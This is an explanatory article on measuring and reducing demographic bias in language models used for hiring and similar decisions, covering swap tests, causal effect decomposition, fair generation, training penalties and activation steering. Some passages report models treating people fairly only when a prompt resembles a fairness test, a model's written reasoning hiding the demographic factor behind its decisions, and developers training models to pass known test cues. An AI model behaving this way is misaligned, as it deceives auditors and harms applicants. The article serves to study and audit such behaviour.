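Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, measured both on the same applications. They had GPT-3.5 rate the candidates in 801 applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district from 1 to 5. Each application contained a résumé and a transcript of a video interview. If an employer accepted only candidates rated 5, women would do better than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants would do better than White ones. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants would do better,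 and men and women would be about equal. With a cut-off of 3, all the groups would be about equal. The estimates of the gaps at the higher cut-offs were imprecise, and even a precisely estimated gap could have come from differences in qualifications.

The researchers then made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. GPT-3.5 and seven other models generally gave moderately higher scores to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates than to White ones. At a cut-off of 4, White applicants succeeded more often even though the swap favoured Black applicants. This could be chance, or something else in the applications may have lowered Black applicants' scores more than the name raised them. Neither measurement can show what that was.

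Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender barely changed the gaps between real applicants. A simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. As Gaebler and colleagues point out, a system that deletes names before scoring would pass any name-swap test but could still penalise people for a group it infers from the rest of the text.

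### Splitting the gap into three parts

The usual diagram has four kinds of variable: the protected attribute A, the confounders Z, the mediators W and the outcome Y. A difference in outcome between groups can arise in three ways. The direct effect runs from the attribute to the outcome, the indirect effect runs through the mediators, and the spurious effect comes from the confounders.

Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim, who study causal definitions of fairness, split the total gap into these three effects. Plečko (2026), in *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, restates their formula. Write Y(a, W_b) for the outcome if one set the attribute to a but gave the mediators the values they would have had under b. Then

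- Direct effect: DE = E[Y(1, W₀) | A = 0] − E[Y(0, W₀) | A = 0]
- Indirect effect: IE = E[Y(1, W₀) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W₁) | A = 0]
- Spurious effect: SE = E[Y(1, W₁) | A = 0] − E[Y(1, W₁) | A = 1]

and

E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = DE − IE − SE.

The last two effects have minus signs because they measure a change from group 1 to group 0, while the direct effect measures a change from group 0 to group 1.

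Suppose the only mediator is an internship, and there are no confounders:

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an internship | 60% | 40% |
| Success rate with an internship | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Success rate without one | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Group 0 succeeds at a rate of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and group 1 at 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46, so the total gap is −0.18. To split the gap, we imagine applicants who have group 0's internships but are treated by the employer as members of group 1. They would succeed at a rate of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54. The direct effect is therefore 0.54 − 0.64 = −0.10. The indirect effect is 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, which contributes −0.08 to the gap.

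A swap test measures only the −0.10, because it doesn't change the internships. If the employer corrected its decisions so that the test found no difference, group 1's success rate would still be 0.08 lower.

The split can depend on which group's applications are used for the swap. If members of group 1 with internships succeeded at a rate of 0.8, like those in group 0, the total gap would be −0.14. A swap on group 0's applications would give −0.04, leaving −0.10 for the rest of the gap. The same swap on group 1's applications would give −0.06, because fewer of them have internships, leaving −0.08. The formula above uses group 0's applications, so an auditor who reports a split should say which group is group 0.

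With confounders, the auditor can calculate every term from

E[Y(a, W_b) | A = c] = Σ E[Y | a, z, w] · P(w | b, z) · P(z | c),

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. The first factor gives the average outcome for people with a given attribute, background and mediators. The second gives the distribution of the mediators, and the third that of the background.

This formula is correct only if the diagram is. The attribute must not affect the confounders. The recorded confounders must account for every link between the attribute and the mediators or the outcome that the attribute does not itself cause. Nothing unrecorded may affect both the mediators and the outcome. The data must also include people from both groups with similar backgrounds and mediators, so that they can be compared.

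### A language model's own version of society

An ordinary scoring program is given a person's record and produces only the outcome, but a language model can also generate the record. If someone asks for a story about a 30-year-old woman, the model may fill in her education, income and health, and it may fill them in differently for a man. A language model therefore has its own version of all three factors in the formula. Plečko's method replaces society's factors with the model's, one at a time, and records how each effect changes.

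Plečko applied it to ten open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, using 8,192 records from each of three US surveys. In the first stage, the prompt included all the real facts about a person except the outcome, and the model wrote a short story that supplied it. In the second stage, the model also made up the mediators, and in the third it made up everything. Another language model then extracted the facts from each story. Its readings matched a human reader's in 96% of the cases where the story was clear.

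These are the effects in the survey data, in percentage points, before any model was used. A positive number means the outcome is more common among Black and Hispanic people than among White people, or among women than among men.

| Outcome | Mediators | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used marijuana in the past month | Education, income | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 0.2 ± 0.7 | 1.8 ± 1.0 |
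| Has diabetes | Education, income, weight, exercise | 5.7 ± 2.0 | 2.7 ± 1.3 | −5.2 ± 1.3 |
| Earns under $50,000 | Education, hours, type of employer | 10.4 ± 1.9 | 0.3 ± 1.3 | 0.5 ± 2.7 |

The income row shows how much "direct" depends on the diagram. Women were about ten percentage points more likely to have low earnings than men with the same education, hours and type of employer. But the diagram doesn't include occupation as a mediator, so if women work in lower-paid occupations, the part of the gap this causes counts as direct. Adding occupation to the diagram would make that part indirect.

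Qwen 3.5 27B's results for diabetes show what a swap test misses. When the model had a person's real education, income, weight and exercise, race made almost no difference to whether it assigned them diabetes (0.2 ± 2.1 points), so it would probably pass a swap test. In the survey, however, minority adults were 5.7 points more likely to have diabetes than comparable White adults. A clinic that used such a model to decide whom to screen could miss cases among minority patients because the model treats the two groups alike. When Qwen generated the whole person, the indirect effect went from +2.7 to −6.3. The characteristics it generated for minority characters made diabetes less likely than those it generated for White characters, the reverse of the survey pattern.

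Plečko also concludes that Gemma 3 27B associates minorities with marijuana use. The direct effect was −3.8 points in the survey and +4.3 ± 2.9 when Gemma generated the mediators and the outcome. The difference is too large to be chance, but the positive sign is less certain, because the effect was −1.8 ± 2.7 when Gemma generated only the outcome and −1.0 ± 8.3 when it generated everything. The stereotype therefore depends partly on the education and income that Gemma generated for its characters.

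Each model has 27 effects, one for each combination of three surveys, three routes and three stages. Depending on the model, between 7% and 44% of them had the opposite sign from the survey, and between 15% and 44% had the same sign but were larger. These shares probably overstate how badly the models misrepresent society, because three of the nine survey effects are indistinguishable from zero and a small random error can reverse or enlarge an effect of 0.2 points. Models from the same developer were no more alike than models from different developers, so an auditor shouldn't assume that results for one version will apply to another.

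Causal conclusions from the first stage are as reliable as those from a swap test, because the prompt contains every fact about the person that could influence the model's answer. Conclusions from the third stage are less reliable, because the model generates the whole person at once. It might generate a low salary first and then make the character a woman as a result, whereas the diagram assumes that sex comes first. Plečko leaves this kind of backward inference for future work. The survey effects used as the benchmark also depend on all the assumptions listed above.

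### When a language model writes the résumé

The indirect route is easier to study when a language model produces the mediator. Many applicants now ask a model to write their résumé, and an employer may use another to screen it. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS in November 2026, tested both steps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the researchers had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations and randomly assigned the applicant's gender in the prompts. After they removed direct references to gender, a classifier could still identify the intended gender 81% of the time.

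Because the researchers assigned gender at random, the gender in the prompt must have caused the differences in wording. A screening model that never sees a name or pronoun could respond to that wording and pass on the difference. *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), from Spain's science media centre (SMC España), reports that the biases accumulated from writing to screening and affected both scores and pay recommendations.

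The average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women scored lower in some male-dominated occupations and higher in some female-dominated ones. The pattern also varied by model and by whether gender was indicated by a name or stated explicitly. Bot Mutiny reports that asking for gender-neutral writing left much of the bias in place. Giving the model more detail about the applicant's education and experience reduced the differences in the résumés, presumably because the model had less to invent, but some differences in screening remained.

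Stanford (2025) describes an earlier study in *Nature* with a similar result. Given the same starting information, ChatGPT wrote résumés that made women seem younger and less experienced than men. A screening model that rewards experience could therefore give these women lower scores even if their gender had no direct effect on the scores.

An auditor can measure both routes in such a system by separately changing the gender given to the writer and the gender shown to the screener. Suppose the screener gives an average score of 80 to résumés written for men and submitted under men's names, 79 to the same résumés under women's names, and 76 to résumés written for women and submitted under women's names. The total gap is then four points, of which one is direct and three come from the wording. A swap test of the screener alone would detect only the direct point. As with an ordinary swap test,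 the auditor needs no causal model of society, because software carries out both steps. The result covers only what the software adds, not any disadvantage that shaped the facts the applicant supplied.

### Removing some routes and keeping others

Splitting a gap doesn't settle how much of it is unfair. In the internship example, an employer might argue that it may prefer applicants who have done internships because they do the job better, even though fewer members of group 1 have had the chance. US law on disparate impact allows a defence of this kind, called business necessity. The employer has to answer for the whole −0.18 unless it can justify using internships, in which case it has to answer only for the −0.10.

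Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, built this choice into a system for writing about people. In their example, an analyst needs invented applicants to test the software of an employment service. The analyst supplies each applicant's sex and age, and wants a language model to add education, employment status and salary. Sex should have no direct effect on employment or salary, but differences that arise through education may stay. The system works in five steps:

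1. A language model identifies the variables in the request.
2. The system fits a statistical model of those variables to survey data.
3. It takes a causal diagram from a library or has a language model propose one.
4. The user chooses which effects to remove and which variables justify an exception, and the system adjusts the data to match.
5. The system draws a record from the adjusted data and instructs the language model to write a story containing exactly those facts.

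The system permits a pathway if it passes through at least one variable the user has excepted. If the user excepts education, the system keeps the pathway from sex through education to salary and the longer one that continues through employment. It still removes the pathway that runs only through employment. For the system to separate the pathways reliably, the user must also except any variable that sex affects and that directly influences an excepted variable, so someone who excepts employment should also except education. The system accepts other choices, but then has to assume that people keep their rank when their group changes, so that a woman whose salary is at the 70th percentile among comparable women would also be at the 70th percentile among comparable men. Data can't confirm this assumption, which is like assuming ρ = 1 in Silva's example of the two test scores.

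If the user removes every effect of the attribute and makes no exceptions, the adjusted distribution is

P_adjusted(y | a, z) = P_society(y | A = 0, z).

Everyone then gets the outcomes of group 0 members with the same background. In the applicant example, where men are group 0, the invented women have the education, jobs and salaries of men their age. If the women are older or younger than the men on average, a gap between the groups can remain unless the user also removes the spurious effect.

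Okanović and colleagues tested the system with four open models on the three surveys that Plečko had used, and on a synthetic population whose equations they wrote themselves. Before removing any of society's gaps, they checked whether the system could reproduce them. For final outcomes such as salary, the gap in Llama 3 8B's own stories differed from the true gap by 4.1 points on average. Putting the true percentages in the prompt raised the average error to 12.4 points. When the system chose the facts, the error was 0.6 points.

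They then removed effects with no exceptions. The table gives the average size of each effect on the final outcomes, in percentage points.

| Effect removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| Indirect | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Spurious | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| All three (total gap) | 6.6 | 0.5 |

The results were very similar for all four models, which is unsurprising because the models only wrote up facts the system had chosen. At least 98.7% of those facts appeared correctly in the stories. The experiment shows that a developer can stop a model from adding its own disparities to invented profiles, but not that the model would judge real applicants fairly. A hiring system also can't replace an applicant's real education with a draw from an adjusted survey.

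For the three surveys, the researchers used the same diagrams to remove the effects and to measure whether the removal had worked. If a diagram is wrong, both steps will contain the same error. The synthetic population is a better test because its true effects are known.

Okanović and colleagues used the synthetic population to test the exception for education. Removing every effect except the one through education reduced the salary gap from 9.3 points to 4.2. Some of the remaining gap comes from the education pathway, which the user chose to keep, but the published totals don't separate this from effects that the system failed to remove. The system did fail to remove all of the direct effect, which the exception doesn't cover. When the researchers tried to remove only that effect under the same exception, 2.3 of 6.7 points remained.

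Excepting a variable is a moral and legal judgement, much like Barach's decision to label some features as merit. But a critic can see from the diagram which variable the analyst excepted and ask for the result without that exception.

### When the diagram is in doubt

Critics who reject treating race or sex as a separable variable will object to any such diagram. People who accept the diagram can still disagree about where its arrows go. Suppose the internship column in the earlier example instead recorded whether people grew up in a certain region. If the group does not affect where people grow up, region is a confounder. The calculation still gives −0.08, but this is now a spurious effect instead of an indirect one. An auditor who holds an employer responsible for inherited disadvantages, but not for regional differences, would reach different verdicts in the two cases even though the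 numbers are the same.

Okanović and colleagues found this ambiguity when they asked language models to propose diagrams for twelve cases, given only the names of the variables. ChatGPT 6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, matched the researchers' diagrams in 51 of 60 attempts. The other nine answers came from two cases. Eight differed in ways the researchers considered plausible, and the ninth was a further reordering that they thought could also fit one reading of the variables. One of the two cases was about whether a platform removes more posts by speakers of some languages than of others. The researchers had assumed that people's language affects what they write about, which makes the content of a post a mediator. In three of five attempts, Astra treated content as something people decide on before putting it into words, which makes it a confounder. Both readings are reasonable, and an auditor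 could mean either by "content".

Leaving a variable out of the model can be a worse error, because it changes the numbers as well as their labels. Suppose half of each group comes from wealthy families, and the chance of success depends only on wealth, at 90% for wealthy applicants and 10% for everyone else. The two groups then succeed equally often, and internships have no effect on success. Wealth also helps people get internships. In group 0, 80% of wealthy people and 40% of others have one, compared with 70% and 10% in group 1. Overall, 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have an internship, as before.

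An auditor without data on wealth will find that applicants with internships succeed 80% of the time in group 1 but only 63% of the time in group 0, because more of group 1's interns are wealthy. Applicants without internships succeed 30% of the time in both groups. From these rates, the formula yields a direct advantage of 0.10 for group 1 and an equal disadvantage through internships, but neither effect exists. An employer accused of direct discrimination could then mistakenly cite the direct advantage in its defense.

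*Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) deals with disagreement about the arrows by using many diagrams at once. Ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸ diagrams, too many to check by hand, so the method resamples the data repeatedly and each time runs an algorithm that searches for diagrams that fit. The user can rule out arrows that make no sense, such as one from income to age. The method then computes each person's counterfactual record under every remaining diagram and reports how much the verdict varies.

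They tried this on artificial data with a group attribute and two other variables. The classifiers saw only the other two variables, so a swap of the attribute could not have changed any prediction. These are the results for one of the classifiers:

| What the auditor assumes | Negative predictions that become positive if the group changes | 95% range across diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 0–68% |
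| The group may affect the other variables, but they can't affect it | 60% | 50–71% |
| The group doesn't affect the first variable | 0.3% | 0–5% |

Every row uses the same data and classifier, but one assumption turns an uncertain result into strong evidence of unfairness, and another turns it into a finding of almost no unfairness. The range in the last row is narrow because the diagrams give similar results once the auditor rules out the arrow, which doesn't show that the auditor was right to rule it out.

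The researchers also tested three classifiers that predicted which defendants in COMPAS, a set of Florida court records, would reoffend. The classifiers didn't see race. When the diagrams allowed race to affect criminal records but not the reverse, between 28% and 39% of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend would have received the opposite prediction if they had been White. In census data on income, when the researchers made no assumptions, the results suggested no discrimination, but with great uncertainty. When they placed sex before occupation, education and marital status in the causal order, the results showed with high confidence that women were treated unfairly. That order is hard to dispute, since a person's job does not determine their sex, so this seems a good use of background knowledge.

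For one COMPAS classifier, every diagram gave the same answer to three decimal places. All the diagrams may still be wrong, because the method assumes that there are no hidden variables, such as differences in policing between neighbourhoods that affect who gets a criminal record. Valério and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by Niki Kilbertus and others, which keeps the diagram fixed and varies the strength of hidden confounding. Wrong arrows and hidden confounding are both concerns for an auditor, who would ideally vary both the arrows and the strength of confounding.

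These tests used tables with fairly few columns. To apply the same methods to prose résumés, an auditor would first have to decide which facts to turn into variables, and anything left out could become a hidden confounder. For a hiring model, the auditor could reasonably report the total gap and the swap result as measurements, and give the indirect and spurious parts as ranges across the causal diagrams that applicants, employers and labour economists consider plausible.

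## Training or steering a model to answer both versions alike

A developer whose model fails a swap test can train it on similar pairs of texts until its answers to both versions match. This usually improves the test result but makes a later pass harder to interpret, because the model may have learned to ignore only the words in the test.

### Penalising the difference between paired answers

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* compared three ways to train a toxicity classifier to pass a word-swap test. Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell "gay" from "straight". Augmentation adds swapped copies of the training comments, with the same labels as the originals. The third method, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

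Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E|g(x) − g(x′)|.

Here J is the ordinary error on comment x with label y, g(x) is the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, and x′ is a randomly swapped version of x. A larger λ penalises differences between the two scores more heavily. Developers still use penalties of this kind. For example, *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) penalises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a model's outputs under different demographic conditions.

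The researchers trained with 35 identity terms and held back others for testing. The table shows the average change in the estimated chance of toxicity when they swapped terms in non-toxic comments.

| Training method | Terms used in training (points) | Held-out terms (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14.0 | 9.1 |
| Augmentation | 12.7 | 8.7 |
| Blindness | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.2 | 7.6 |

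The pairing penalty almost eliminated the gap for the terms it was trained on, but reduced it by only a sixth for the others. An auditor who tested only the training terms would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

Overall accuracy barely changed, but the classifier with λ = 5 caught fewer toxic comments that mentioned identity terms. It misjudged 83 comments that the ordinary classifier got right, and corrected only 20 of that classifier's mistakes. In 27 of the 83, swapping the identity term should have changed the answer. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments didn't solve this problem, because the classifier still learned to treat the terms as nearly interchangeable everywhere.

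Two equal answers can also both be wrong. The blind classifier gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same 61% chance of being toxic, so it passed the swap test on this pair. The ordinary classifier had correctly given the second sentence only 2%.

### Does the text cause the label?

The pairing penalty needs a second version of each text, which can be hard to write. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, look for a constraint that a developer can apply to ordinary data instead. Let Z be something that should not affect a prediction, and X(z) the text that would have existed if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

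f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′.

Nobody observes both versions of a text, so the researchers worked out the statistical pattern an invariant predictor would produce in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label.

A model that predicts a film's rating from a written review might be required to ignore the film's genre. The reviewer's opinion comes first and shapes the text, so the label causes the text. If reviewers liked 70% of romantic comedies and 40% of horror films, a perfect model would predict "liked" at those same rates. It would satisfy the correct constraint, which is that predictions don't depend on genre among reviews with the same rating. Requiring equal rates of "liked" for both genres would force the model to misjudge at least 15% of the reviews, if there were equally many of each genre.

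Now consider a model that predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Suppose half of the reviews of each kind are detailed. Positive reviews are more often about books, and book buyers vote more generously:

| | Detailed reviews voted helpful | Brief reviews voted helpful |
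|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 40% |
| Negative | 60% | 20% |

A model that looks only at detail makes the same predictions for positive and negative reviews overall, which is the correct constraint here. But among reviews voted helpful, two thirds of the positive ones are detailed, compared with three quarters of the negative ones. A constraint that compared only reviews with the same label would penalise this difference and push the model to use sentiment to remove it. (Veitch and colleagues show that the same-label constraint can be right even when the text causes the label, if the association comes from how someone selected the data and not from a confounder.)

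Their experiments with BERT, an early language model, support the theory. They altered the spelling of "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that it correlated with the star rating, then trained models to predict the rating. Reversing the spelling changed as few as 1.4% of predictions with the correct constraint and 2.8% with the wrong one, and strong versions of the wrong constraint badly damaged accuracy. In another task where the label caused the text, the wrong constraint made the model more sensitive to the words it was supposed to ignore.

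For a protected attribute, the overall constraint is demographic parity and the same-label constraint is equalised odds, which requires equal predictions for people with the same true outcome. A person's profession shapes their biography, so equalised odds suits a model that predicts professions from biographies. A recruiter's decision is based on the résumé, which suggests using demographic parity for a model that predicts that decision.

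Parity can still be the wrong constraint for hiring, because the theory assumes that the parts of a text unaffected by Z (here, the name) are also statistically independent of it. A name doesn't cause years of experience, but the two are correlated if barriers in the job market shorten some groups' careers. Imposing parity between names would then make the model disregard some real experience. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method discards too much information in such cases. Paired résumés are a better choice if the aim is only to remove the effect of the name.

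Meeting the constraint also doesn't guarantee invariance for each person. Cotta and Maddison (2024), in *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models*, point out that this kind of training can only equalise the distribution of predictions, overall or within chosen strata such as people with the same label. Their method requires no training. A language model removes the attribute from the input, adds a randomly chosen one, and answers the question. The method repeats this several times and returns the most common answer. It works with models whose internals are secret, but relies on the language model to find every reference to the attribute.

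### Rewards that never compare the two prompts

Developers usually train chatbots with a reward model, a program that learns from people's preferences how to score answers. Demir and colleagues explained in October 2026 that this doesn't teach a chatbot to treat groups alike, because neither the reward model's training nor the chatbot's compares an answer given to a woman with one given to a man. The reward model learns only from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Adding five points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not affect its training, so scores for different prompts need not be on the same scale. The chatbot then learns through GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes those with above-average scores more likely.

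The reward model they used was also biased. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher when the prompt mentioned a White person instead of a Black person, or a man instead of a woman. This preference cancels out in GRPO because it applies to every answer to the prompt. But answers also scored higher under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender. This difference doesn't cancel out, so training rewards the chatbot for tailoring its answers to the group.

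Their main remedy, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be a prompt about a woman, x′ the same prompt about a man, and y and y′ the chatbot's answers. A set of fixed rules, τ, swaps words such as "she" and "he" in an answer. Training then adds a penalty on

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²,

where r is the reward. The first term checks whether answers written for the man would score as well as the woman's own answers once their wording refers to a woman. The second does the reverse. Harmless differences in phrasing cost nothing if the answers are equally good.

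The researchers compared this with a simpler method, Response Matching, which penalises differences in the model's next-word probabilities between the two prompts. They used a model with four billion parameters and 1,737 pairs of prompts that should get equivalent answers. Three other language models judged whether the answers varied with race or gender in substance, tone or assumed ability.

Ordinary GRPO made the answers more helpful but less even-handed. Response Matching did well on tests with fixed answer choices but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked about the role of a female change-management executive, the model described a champion of gender inclusion. For a male executive, it described a general manager of change and added a section on why gender doesn't matter. The next-word probabilities were very similar, but small differences accumulate over a long answer. The main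 method got the best ratings from the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness.

However, no method stopped the bias from growing during training. The starting model, which the researchers had trained on prompts that didn't mention people, was more even-handed than any of the final models, though less helpful. When they added prompts for which race or gender does matter, the main method ended with as large a gap on DiscrimEval's yes-or-no decisions as ordinary GRPO. The judges' ratings are also noisy, partly because each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine the other. Since τ changes only explicit words, the penalty may also miss differences that come from names.

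### Steering a model's activations

A developer can also change a model while it runs, without retraining it. At each layer, a model represents its input as a list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a chosen list of numbers, called a vector, to these activations to push the model towards or away from some behaviour.

Anderson and colleagues tried this in November 2026 on TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables and uses the same general architecture as language models. They ran it on original records, on copies in which only race was changed, and on copies in which a language model also made wider changes. They derived the steering vector from the difference in activations between the originals and the edited copies.

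They discarded the wider edits that violated the estimated causal structure, which left only 271 pairs of medical records. LiNGAM, the algorithm that estimated the structure, assumes linear effects and no hidden confounders. If either assumption is wrong, the check may have rejected some good edits and kept some bad ones.

They steered at the layer where disabling the model's computation most reduced the effect of race, though only by 1.6%. The table shows the change in percentage points after steering. The effect of race is the average difference between the predicted probabilities for the two versions of a record.

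| Source of the steering vector | Medical: effect of race | Medical: accuracy | Criminal justice: effect of race | Criminal justice: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, race only | −15.4 | −5.5 | −8.9 | −4.3 |
| Criminal justice, race only | −12.5 | −1.0 (not significant) | +16.5 | −2.5 (not significant) |
| Medical, wider edits | −2.1 | 0.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Criminal justice, wider edits | −8.8 | 0.0 | −4.6 | −0.6 (not significant) |

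Steering reduced the effect in seven of eight cases, including all four in which the vector came from the other table, but made it much worse in the eighth. The race-only vectors shrank the effect more but also tended to reduce accuracy more. Anderson and colleagues suggest that these vectors partly represent how unusual a record is when only race has been changed. The comparison is confounded because the two kinds of edit also differed in sample size and filtering.

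Steering can shrink race's effect on a model's probabilities without making the model less sensitive to race. Adding the same vector to a layer's activations for both versions of a record doesn't change the difference between those activations. Suppose a model gives the two versions probabilities of 50% and 60%, and steering raises both log-odds by 3. The probabilities become 95.3% and 96.8%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 1.5 even though race changes the log-odds by as much as before. An auditor should therefore also report the effect on the log-odds.

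### From names to colleges

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, removed the difference more directly, in models that screened résumés for IT jobs. They first told the models not to discriminate, which worked well in a simple prompt. Then they added a real company's name, locations and description of its culture. With Meta's details, the margin by which Mistral Small 24B favoured Black candidates rose from 2 points to 11. Other models also began to favour Black candidates and women. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description had little effect.

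Part of this increase probably came from having more candidates close to the cut-off. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the simple prompt and 40% with the realistic one. On the log-odds scale, its preference grew from about 0.18 to 0.46, a factor of two and a half rather than more than five. The simple test still missed most of the preference that appeared in realistic use.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet reached different decisions on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's demographic details, but it never mentioned race or gender in its reasoning.

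To remove the bias, the researchers calculated the average activations for prompts about each group, in a separate set of artificial scenarios. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u that represents race. They then changed every activation v to

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if Black and White names put activations at 2 and 6 along u, the edit moves both to 4 and leaves everything else in place. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1.

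Karvonen and Marks also tested a cue they had not used to learn the direction. They removed names from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or at a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured the Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference too. This is good evidence that the fix can transfer from one cue to another. They acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, but argue that editing a race direction would not have removed the preference if race had nothing to do with it. Editing an unrelated direction in the same way would be a useful control.

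Nguyen and Tan (2025) found less transfer in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. They looked for the part of a model's activations that represents the race suggested by a name. In Gemma 2B, averaging that part across applicants reduced bias by 37% to 57%. The representation they found using university admissions prompts also worked for hiring, but it could fail when they changed the layout of the admissions prompt or stated the applicant's race explicitly. Transfer was even weaker in a small Llama model. The two studies don't directly conflict, because Nguyen and Tan used a different method and much smaller models than Karvonen and Marks. Together, the results suggest that a developer has to test transfer for each model and cue.

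### How a penalty can move to another cue

Training a model to ignore names can make it rely more on other signs of race. Suppose a model learns to predict a recruiter's past scores for 100 equally qualified applicants. The recruiter gave the 50 White applicants 80 each and the 50 Black applicants 75 each. Only 20 applicants, all of them Black, went to a historically Black college.

If names reveal race perfectly, the model can subtract five points for a Black name and ignore which college an applicant attended. If a training penalty then stops it from using names, its best prediction is 75 for applicants from the Black college and 78.1 for everyone else, because 30 of the remaining 80 applicants are Black. The model now passes every name swap, but it subtracts 3.1 points for attending the Black college, which it previously ignored. It still scores Black applicants 1.25 points lower than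 White applicants on average.

The developer's penalty worked as intended, but the training scores still contain the recruiter's bias, so any remaining sign of race, such as the college, helps to predict them. If the scores were corrected, the college would no longer help.

There is some evidence that current models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar cues. The 19 models described earlier slightly favoured Black names but heavily penalised African American Vernacular English. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) tried to vary the cue while keeping the identity the same. They gave models everyday moral dilemmas and either labelled the people involved, for example as Hispanic women, or supplied a logic puzzle from which the model could work out the labels.

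With the labels, learning someone's identity sometimes led a model to abandon the option that was better for that person. This happened 4.4 percentage points more often on average with the hardest puzzles than with the labels, while changes in the person's favour became only 0.9 points more common. The pattern remained when the researchers counted only correctly solved puzzles. They call this performative compliance, meaning that a model behaves fairly when a prompt resembles a fairness test and less fairly otherwise.

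This fits the worry about training on obvious cues, but it isn't strong evidence of hidden discrimination. Men and White people also did worse in the puzzle version, so the worse results weren't limited to disadvantaged groups. Solving a difficult puzzle might make a model judge anyone more harshly. A puzzle about people's favourite colours would help separate that effect from the effect of hiding their race. Three of the models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the opposite direction.

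### Testing a model after the fix

An employer who buys a "debiased" hiring model should test it with cues that the developer did not use. If the developer trained on names, the employer could try other names, colleges, membership of a women's engineering society, and covering letters in different dialects. The employer should also run each test on the model from before the fix. Without that comparison, the 3.1-point college penalty in the example above might look like an old problem that the developer had missed, when the training had created it.

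The auditor should also vary the context. Karvonen and Marks found that asking for a short explanation before the decision removed the racial gap in three leading models, but the gap returned when they told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. All three would have passed a test that included explanations but not the strict cut-off. The best context to start with is the employer's own job advert, instructions and usual acceptance rate.

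Finally, the auditor should check that the model can still perform its task. When Nguyen and Tan told Gemma 2B that race and gender must not influence its hiring decisions, their measure of bias fell to zero because the model rejected every candidate. Less extreme changes are easier to miss. Karvonen and Marks's edit lowered Gemma-3 12B's score on a general knowledge test by 3.7 points and raised its acceptance rate in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%. They attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that probably can't explain all of this one. Closing a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more White candidates would raise the overall rate by 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. Together these would account for only 12 of the 13.5 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more likely to accept candidates from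 every group.

An auditor can check whether training or steering has made a model's hiring decisions worse by comparing its decisions before and after the change with experienced recruiters' ratings of a sample of real applications. The sample should include pairs that differ in a relevant qualification, because a model that has learned to ignore small edits may also ignore relevant ones. The auditor should also keep some of the test's cues secret, because a developer who knows all of them can train the model to pass.
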